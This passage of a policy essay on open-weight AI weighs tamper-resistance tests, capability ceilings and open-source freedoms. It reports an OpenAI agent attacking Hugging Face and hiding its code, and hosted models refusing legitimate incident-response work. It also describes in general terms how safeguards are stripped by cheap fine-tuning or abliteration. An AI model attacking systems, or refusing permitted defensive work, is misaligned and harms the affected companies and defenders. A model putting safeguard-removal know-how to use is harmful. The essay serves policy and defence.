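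Vetted downloads become riskier as more people receive the weights. If 500 researchers each have a 0.2% chance per year of leaking the weights or having them stolen, the chance of at least one leak or theft within a year is about 63%. A dangerous model released this way would therefore need durable safeguards too, or a much smaller group of users.

### Proposals in Washington

American lawmakers considered several new rules in 2026, but none appears to have included a test of whether safeguards survive tampering.

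In September, senators were discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The proposal would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also considering a power to block unsafe models, though companies could challenge a block in federal court. Reuters could not determine what "reasonable steps" would cover, but for an open-weight model they could include testing its safeguards by attacking them. President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules.

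OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for mandatory testing. According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI's proposal is based on capabilities and includes independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July, would let the government order a developer to shut down a dangerous system and fine it up to $20 million for each day it failed to comply, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. The bill would be harder to apply to open weights because a developer can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. SB 1047's final text avoided this problem by covering only copies under the developer's control, but it is unclear whether the new bill does the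 same.

Other proposals could prevent a state from trying again. A draft House bill from June would stop states from requiring tests before release, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a trade instead of a ban. American laboratories would get the protection from antitrust law that they want in order to cooperate on security. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would give companies a reason to make their models safe enough to publish, but it would work only if evaluators could fail a model even when its release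 was due.

### What a workable rule would have to fix

A regulator could write the requirement as an inequality. As in the TAR paper's definition, a(θ) stands for the weights θ after an attack a. Let D be a score for how much dangerous help the model gives. The developer may publish if:

D(a(θ)) ≤ T for every attack a that costs no more than B

T is the highest acceptable score and B is the attacker's budget. SB 1047 specified no attacker's budget, and in place of a maximum score it used the phrase "unreasonable risk". The regulator would also have to decide which models need the test, who runs it and how long a result stays valid.

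Suppose a company filters specialist virology out of its training data, then trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations. Testers ask the model 200 questions about problems that arise when making a dangerous virus, and count the useful answers. The regulator has set T at 30%.

| Version tested | Useful answers |
|---|---|
| The model as the company plans to release it | 3% |
| After $1,000 spent on removing refusals | 9% |
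| After $100,000 spent on removing refusals and teaching virology | 24% |
| After $400,000 | 31% |
| After $800,000 | 38% |
| An unfiltered model of similar general ability, without refusals | 55% |

**Which models need the test.** SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover this model, which illustrates Newsom's concern about size. A rule based only on the score after removing refusals would also miss it, because 9% is well below the limit. The regulator should look at how a similar model scores without any safeguards, not even filtering. That score is 55%, so the company's case for release relies on the filtering, and testers need to attack the filtering. A lower computing threshold could still spare developers of small general-purpose models the cost of testing, as long as the rule also covered specialised biology models.

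The model passes if the attacker's budget, B, is $100,000 and fails if it is $400,000. The regulator would also have to say what the budget includes. For the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, the data would probably have cost far more than the computing. One team can share an altered model with everyone else, so B should reflect the best-funded attacker who is likely to share a copy, even if most users could spend far less.

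A rule requiring proof of tamper resistance before release would need testers who try to break the model's safeguards themselves. SB 1047 would have had auditors check whether a developer followed the law, but it did not require them to attack the model. The auditors in the Senate proposal would test products directly, which is closer to what the rule needs. Testers would have to be skilled at training models, since a weak tester would pass models that a better one could break. *Beyond the Binary* suggests pairing AI institutes with security agencies so that classified knowledge can inform the tests. Testers should share full records of a successful attack only with other vetted testers, because those records would help attackers.

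With only 200 questions, a score of 24% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the true rate could be just under 30%. A careful regulator would compare the upper end of that range with the limit and judge the model on the most successful attack, not the average. On this basis, the model barely passes at $100,000. A test with 1,000 questions would reduce the margin of error to less than three points.

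Suppose the cost of any given attack halves each year. After two years, the $400,000 attack costs $100,000, and the model no longer meets the standard under which the company published it. Withdrawing approval would not recall the copies people already have. SB 1047's annual review had the same limitation. The regulator therefore has to allow for cheaper attacks before release. To protect against a $100,000 attacker for three years, it would have to test against an $800,000 attack today, and the model would fail with 38%.

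### Would the rule amount to a ban?

The main argument for a requirement is that it lets a regulator act before an irreversible release, instead of investigating after the first serious incident, when it is too late. A requirement would also reward better defences. In the example, the company pays for filtering but gains little from it if competitors can publish unfiltered models. If every developer had to pass the test, the company's ability to publish at all would depend on good filtering. One developer's durable safeguards also achieve little while attackers can use another developer's model, and a shared rule would solve this problem.

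Critics can reply that, because no method has withstood every attack, the rule would ban all open models above the trigger. This is nearly true for computer security, where data filtering is difficult and refusals are easy to remove. The objection is weaker for biology, since data filtering has worked in small models and might allow some larger ones to pass. But nobody has publicly shown that it works in a leading model, so at first the rule might block almost everything it covered.

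Whether blocking a model's release would be acceptable depends on what the model could do. Understanding AI compares such models to trucks, which nobody would ban just because people can turn them into bombs. The comparison fits models that could help with hacking, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. SB 1047 did not clearly let developers count such benefits when judging whether a risk was reasonable. A future rule should, perhaps by setting a higher risk limit for hacking and letting defenders use a model before its general release. The case for blocking a release is stronger when a model could help people work with dangerous viruses, because relatively few people need that help for legitimate work, and they could use a monitored service.

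Developers might also train their safeguards to survive only the official attacks. If the regulator publishes a list of 26 attacks, safeguards may withstand all of them but fail against a slightly different one. The public would then have the kind of false assurance that followed the first claims for TAR. Testers could keep some attacks secret and change them for each model. They would also have to limit retests, because if an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a developer that submits five versions has about a 41% chance that at least one passes.

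Foreign releases are harder to deal with. The Manhattan Institute describes Chinese models as the global default for open weights, and a rule that stopped only American companies might strengthen their position. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would instead promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

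A government can apply its rule to any company that offers weights in its market, as the EU does, but it can't prevent people from downloading a model hosted elsewhere. The rule would protect against an ability only until somebody outside its reach published a similar model. That might take a few months for hacking, and could take longer for biology if the leading developers abroad also filtered their data. An international agreement would help most, though Z.ai's decision to delay GLM-5.3's weights suggests that some foreign developers may take precautions without one.

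### Does restriction move the risk out of sight?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open weights may make AI less safe. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, starts from the shortage of computing power outside a few countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of these have the processors needed for AI. Most countries therefore cannot train leading models, and downloading weights is one of their few ways to adapt a model without depending on a foreign company.

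If governments restrict weights without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and developers outside Western regulation. Officials would then see less of what people do with AI. As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Gomes adds that closed models are vulnerable too. In one experiment, researchers weakened the safety training of a hosted OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

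This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restricting a dangerous model's weights would increase harm. Smugglers have to move processors physically, and employees who use a forbidden chatbot are mostly trying to do their jobs. Officials also can see little of how people use open weights, whereas a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can watch for abuse.

Gomes's argument is strongest against broad restrictions. A rule that covered only the most dangerous models would leave smaller ones available, including those a ministry or hospital could run on ordinary servers. Gomes accepts that limits can reduce risks from extreme capabilities, and thinks monitored cloud services with subsidised access could keep more users under supervision. A government that required proof of tamper resistance could offer such a service for models that failed to meet the requirement.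 This would not satisfy a country that wanted full control of its model, but it would reduce the incentive to get models from other sources.

Gomes would prefer to build controls into AI processors. These controls could keep a signed record of large training runs, restrict the most capable models to approved machines and require regular compliance checks. However, older processors without them would remain in use for years. The plan is also poorly suited to dealing with safeguard removal because, as Gomes acknowledges, the most dangerous modifications need very little computing power. A record of large training runs would probably miss them. Restricting models to approved machines could do more, but only once most hardware that can run them has the controls.

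### A capability ceiling instead

Instead of requiring proof of durability, a regulator could assume that safeguards will fail. Under this rule, a capability ceiling, a developer may publish a model only if it would be acceptable with its safeguards removed. The early version of SB 1047 came close to this, and OpenAI used similar reasoning when it tested gpt-oss. The table applies both approaches to three models. In the durability tests, the attacker has a budget of $100,000.

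| Model | Proof of tamper resistance required for every model | Proof required only above a danger threshold | Ceiling with all safeguards assumed absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak model with removable refusals | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| The filtered model described above | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| A strong hacking model with removable refusals | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Requiring proof for every model makes little sense, because it would block harmless ones. The other two rules disagree only about the filtered model.

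Testers can apply the ceiling to a model that relies on refusals by removing them and measuring what the model can do without them. Filtering is harder to handle, because no version of the filtered model contains the missing knowledge. If testers use the unfiltered model's score of 55%, they ignore the filtering, and the company has no regulatory reason to filter. If they only remove the refusals and accept the resulting 9%, they assume that nobody will restore the knowledge. To get a figure in between, they have to try to restore the knowledge within a stated budget, which is a test of tamper resistance.

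A sensible rule would combine the two. The ceiling would apply by default, so no developer could rely on refusals to justify a dangerous release. A developer that had filtered its data could ask for an exception, but it would have to show that independent testers could not bring the model above the limit. The testers' budget would have to be large enough to account for attacks becoming cheaper. In the example, the model would still fail testing at $800,000, so the company would have to filter more thoroughly or keep the weights closed.

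## Does tamper resistance conflict with the freedom to modify a model?

A rule that rewards durable safeguards gives developers a reason to make their models harder to change, and being able to change a model is much of why people want open weights. Whether durable safeguards conflict with the freedom to modify a model depends on the method. Training a model to resist changes reduces that freedom if it works, but people can still freely modify a model that was built without dangerous knowledge.

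### The freedoms in the two definitions

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has an Open Source AI Definition. A system qualifies only if people are free to:

- use it for any purpose without asking permission
- study how it works and inspect its parts
- modify it for any purpose, including to change what it produces
- share it with others, altered or unaltered, for any purpose

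The OSI took these from an older list by the Free Software Foundation (FSF), which campaigns for users' control over their software. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* gives the foundation's four freedoms as the freedom to run a program for any purpose, study and change it, pass on copies, and pass on changed copies. Neither list makes an exception for harmful purposes.

Neither organisation appears to have taken a position on safeguards that resist removal. The FSF came closest in April 2026, when it criticised "Responsible AI" licences, which forbid harmful uses such as crime prediction. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the foundation's argument that people who want software to reduce injustice should oppose limits on its use. But the foundation was objecting to legal terms, and a developer can make a model hard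 to alter without adding legal restrictions.

Most open-weight models already fail these definitions for other reasons. To satisfy the OSI, a developer must also publish the code used to train and run the model, and describe the training data well enough for a skilled person to build something substantially equivalent. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) list Llama, Mixtral and Granite as models that don't comply, and OLMo as one example of open-source AI. Some models also fail because their licences restrict use. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) lists Llama, Gemma and many DeepSeek models among those with such licences. Many newer models have permissive licences, but their developers rarely publish the data or the training code.

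The FSF asks for more than the OSI. According to FOSS Force, the FSF will not call a machine-learning application free unless the training data itself comes with the four freedoms. In its slides for the 2025 FOSDEM conference, the FSF adds that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as adjust the finished one.

A developer that adds a durable safeguard to a typical open-weight model therefore doesn't give up open-source status, because the model never had it. But people can alter such models freely today, and the safeguard could take away some of that ability.

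### Permission and ability

A licence determines what a person may do with a model. What they can actually do also depends on how the developer trained it.

| Method | Legal permission to modify | Practical ability to modify |
|---|---|---|
| Licence that forbids removing safeguards | Limited | Not limited |
| Training that makes all modification harder | Not limited | Limited for everyone, as far as the method works |
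| Training that blocks only certain changes | Not limited | Limited for those changes, with possible side effects on others |
| Leaving knowledge out of the training data | Not limited | Not limited, but users must supply what is missing |

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, present SpecDef, a method that makes all modification harder by slowing further training in general. A textbook case illustrates how this can work. Training adjusts the weights in steps that reduce error. The steps have to be small enough not to overshoot where the slope of the error changes fastest, so progress is slow where the slope changes least. If L is the largest curvature (the rate at which the slope changes) and m the smallest, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to L/m. A developer who could raise this ratio from 100 to 10,000 without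 changing the model's answers would make training take about a hundred times as long. SpecDef relies on a related connection between training speed and the structure of the weights.

Such a slowdown affects training for every purpose equally. A $50 attack would cost $5,000, and so would a $50 project to teach the model Basque. A criminal group might pay that, but volunteers probably couldn't. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training by enlarging the model, with the enlargement growing only linearly. Honest users could do the same, but many would not know how. The method might therefore hinder amateurs with harmless projects more than the skilled attackers it was meant for.

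Immunization aims to make a model resist learning a chosen harmful ability but still learn everything else normally. TAR, which trains a safeguard against simulated attacks, has a similar aim. If immunization worked perfectly, the Basque project would go ahead as usual, and only people training the model towards the blocked ability would notice.

Current methods fall well short of this. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on models that generate or classify images, with further tests on language models. The protection was fitted too closely to the attack used in training. After easy changes to the attack, many protected models relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as unprotected ones. Safeguards this weak do little to limit the freedom to modify a model for anyone who knows which settings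 to change.

Tamper resistance can still disadvantage ordinary users. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports the results of fine-tuning a language model on harmless data after adding a protection called BECON. The protected model learned to judge the sentiment of film reviews as well as the unprotected one, and it was better at sorting news articles by topic (88.47% against 84.10%). But it did worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, although BECON was not meant to block mathematics. Three tasks are too few to show a pattern. One possible explanation is that sorting text needs only a small adjustment to the model, while multi-step reasoning needs a larger one that the protection hinders. If so, the loss would be greatest for modifications that need the largest adjustments. The protection also weakened when attackers trained for longer or in larger steps.

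The models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on data with certain knowledge filtered out. They withstood far more fine-tuning than models with added defences, but they contain no mechanism to block it, and anyone with the right documents can teach them the missing facts. The GNU Project says that the freedom to run a program doesn't depend on what the program can do. By that standard, lacking knowledge of virology doesn't make a model less free.

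Filtering training data fits the OSI's disclosure rules fairly well. A developer would have to publish its filtering methods and code. Attackers would learn from these what was missing, though an expert could probably guess most of it anyway. Outsiders could also examine how the developer had filtered its data, which they currently have to take on trust.

### The comparison with locked devices

Free-software advocates have dealt with a similar problem. TiVo's digital video recorders ran Linux, and the company published the source code as the licence required. But the recorders checked for a digital signature and would not run a version that the owner had changed. The GNU Project calls this practice "tivoization" and says it turns the freedom to change a program into "an empty pretense". In response, version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3) requires companies that sell consumer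 devices containing GPLv3 software to give owners what they need to install modified versions.

An open-weight model with a durable safeguard looks much the same at first. If the model had an MIT licence, people would be allowed to remove its refusals, but the developer's training would stop them. The GNU Project holds that freedom has to be practical, so by its standard the permission alone wouldn't be enough.

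Tamper-resistant models differ from TiVo's locked recorders in two important ways. First, a locked recorder will not run altered software, whereas an ordinary computer will run any weights its owner gives it. Tamper resistance only makes it harder to produce a good altered version. Second, TiVo could still change the software on its recorders when their owners could not. GPLv3 makes an exception for devices on which nobody, including the manufacturer, can install a new version. A safeguard that hinders everyone equally is closer to that exception, while a model that only its developer could modify would be much closer to TiVo's recorders.

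A developer that makes its published weights tamper-resistant would probably keep an unprotected copy for its own work. The GNU Project's free-software definition also says that source code is the form in which developers prefer to make changes, and that deliberately obscured code doesn't count. If the developer builds its next version from the unprotected copy, everybody else has received something like obscured code.

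The OSI's definition creates a similar difficulty by suggesting that developers might publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at important stages of training. If a developer added its safeguard at the end, an earlier checkpoint would give everyone the model without it. Filtering the training data from the start avoids this weakness, since the model lacked the knowledge at every stage.

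Ordinary refusals don't conflict with the freedom to modify a model, because they are easy to remove. The GNU Project says a program that arbitrarily rejects some inputs can still be free software, since users can remove the code responsible and share the result. People do roughly the same thing when they abliterate a model to remove its refusals. A developer who succeeded in making refusals durable would therefore create a conflict.

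### Who bears the cost

Safety researchers would suffer most from tamper resistance, because they often make harmful changes to models on purpose. To learn how a model becomes deceptive, or what a criminal could do with it, a researcher may have to train it to misbehave. The safeguard would block this training along with attacks, since both may use identical data. A well-funded team could probably get around the block, but a graduate student might have to choose another model. Outsiders would also find it harder to repeat a developer's malicious fine-tuning test, although their failure would be some evidence that the safeguard worked.

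The method of tamper resistance matters a great deal to biologists. Suppose a virology laboratory wants a model to help it interpret failed experiments. If the developer filtered virology out of the training data, the laboratory can fine-tune the model on its own papers and records, which an attacker would struggle to collect. The computing would be cheap for a small model. If the developer instead trained the model to resist learning virology, those documents would be of little use. Filtering therefore favours legitimate specialists over attackers in a way that blocking new learning does not, though teaching a large model a whole field could still cost more than a small laboratory can afford.

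Developers who adapt models to new languages don't need dangerous abilities, so tamper resistance harms them only through its side effects. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, describes local applications that reflect linguistic and cultural diversity as a benefit of open models. The BECON results include no test of learning a new language. Developers of immunization methods could easily add one, and it would be more informative than another English classification task.

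Tamper resistance could also make a developer's biases harder to remove. Thinking Machines points out that every model carries the assumptions and biases of the people who trained it, and that open weights let others inspect and revise them. A developer could use the same method to make it hard to remove a model's refusal to explain how to spread a pathogen or its refusal to criticise a government. This is a reason to prefer methods that limit only specialist knowledge, such as filtering papers on virus transmission out of the training data, because they leave people free to change the model's opinions.

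### Hugging Face's investigation in July 2026

The best-known case of safeguards obstructing legitimate work is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in by OpenAI's models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), investigators first tried to analyse the attacker's log with leading closed models through commercial APIs. Their requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

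The team switched to GLM-5.2. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A later technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), adds that open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, helped decipher most of the code that the agent had encrypted and split into pieces. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), the report also identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies' teams made contact.

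Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, and he has opposed restrictions on them before. Hugging Face was more careful in its own disclosure, saying that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before an incident happens.

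The case shows that safeguards on a hosted model can block urgent defensive work and that an open-weight model can be a good substitute. It is weaker evidence about the freedom to modify a model. Hugging Face describes running GLM-5.2, not altering it, and in US government tests the model had refused none of ten exploit-building tasks. A version of GLM-5.2 that resisted all further training would presumably have worked just as well. But if GLM-5.2 had come with safeguards as strict as Claude's and nobody could remove them, it would have blocked Hugging Face's work too.

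One incident also can't show how often this happens, though The Indian Express reports that several security researchers had complained about overly strict safeguards on Anthropic's models. Hugging Face is unusual in having the hardware and staff to run a very large model at short notice. The case involved computer security, where the same knowledge is used for both attack and defence, so it is weak evidence about whether biologists need unrestricted models.

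### Narrow limits in exchange for wider openness

Some people who value openness may still want durable safeguards because governments might restrict open weights in general, including harmless models, if somebody used an altered model in a serious attack. A narrow limit on dangerous biology would then protect everyone else's freedom to modify models.

Officials have already reacted this way to a closed model. According to Forlini, the Trump administration's export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June followed reports of a jailbreak in Fable's cyber safeguards. Some governments would also like openness with conditions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* cites a French government centre that favours highly open models whose licences rule out unethical uses. Political pressure can also favour fewer restrictions. After the Hugging Face incident, David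 Sacks, a former White House adviser, argued that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models perform freely.

The argument for narrow limits depends on a prediction about how governments would behave, and a critic can argue the opposite, that officials may ask for more limits once developers can make them permanent. The argument also fails if the safeguard fails, because an attack using a supposedly protected model might provoke an even stronger reaction. It is most convincing for filtering, which has the best evidence of durability and leaves people free to add what they need.

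The FSF's reasoning may allow for such a bargain. *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a thread on the OSI's forum, quotes the foundation as accepting that a developer can have valid moral reasons to withhold training data, such as medical records. The foundation would still call such an application nonfree, but said using it could be ethically excusable. The foundation was not discussing safeguards, but a developer could take the same approach to a model that resists dangerous changes, by giving its reasons openly and not calling the model open source.

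Vetted access could reduce the burden on people with legitimate needs. A developer might publish a filtered model for everyone and let approved virologists use an unfiltered one on the developer's servers. This costs more, because the developer must train two models or find a way to separate the dangerous knowledge from the rest. It also does not meet either definition, since people must ask permission and may be refused. An independent panel with published criteria and a right of appeal would make arbitrary refusals less likely, but applicants in countries without a recognised institution might still be at a disadvantage.

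Hosted access suits biology better than incident response. A virologist can usually wait a few weeks for approval and may not mind working on somebody else's servers. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July, so the company would have needed approval before it began. Hugging Face described a second benefit of running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which was that the attack data and credentials stayed inside the company. A developer could give such defenders an unrestricted copy in advance to run on their own machines, though the copy might leak. Thinking Machines, whose plan for staged releases includes vetted defenders, warns that the stages must move quickly enough for what defenders learn to remain useful.
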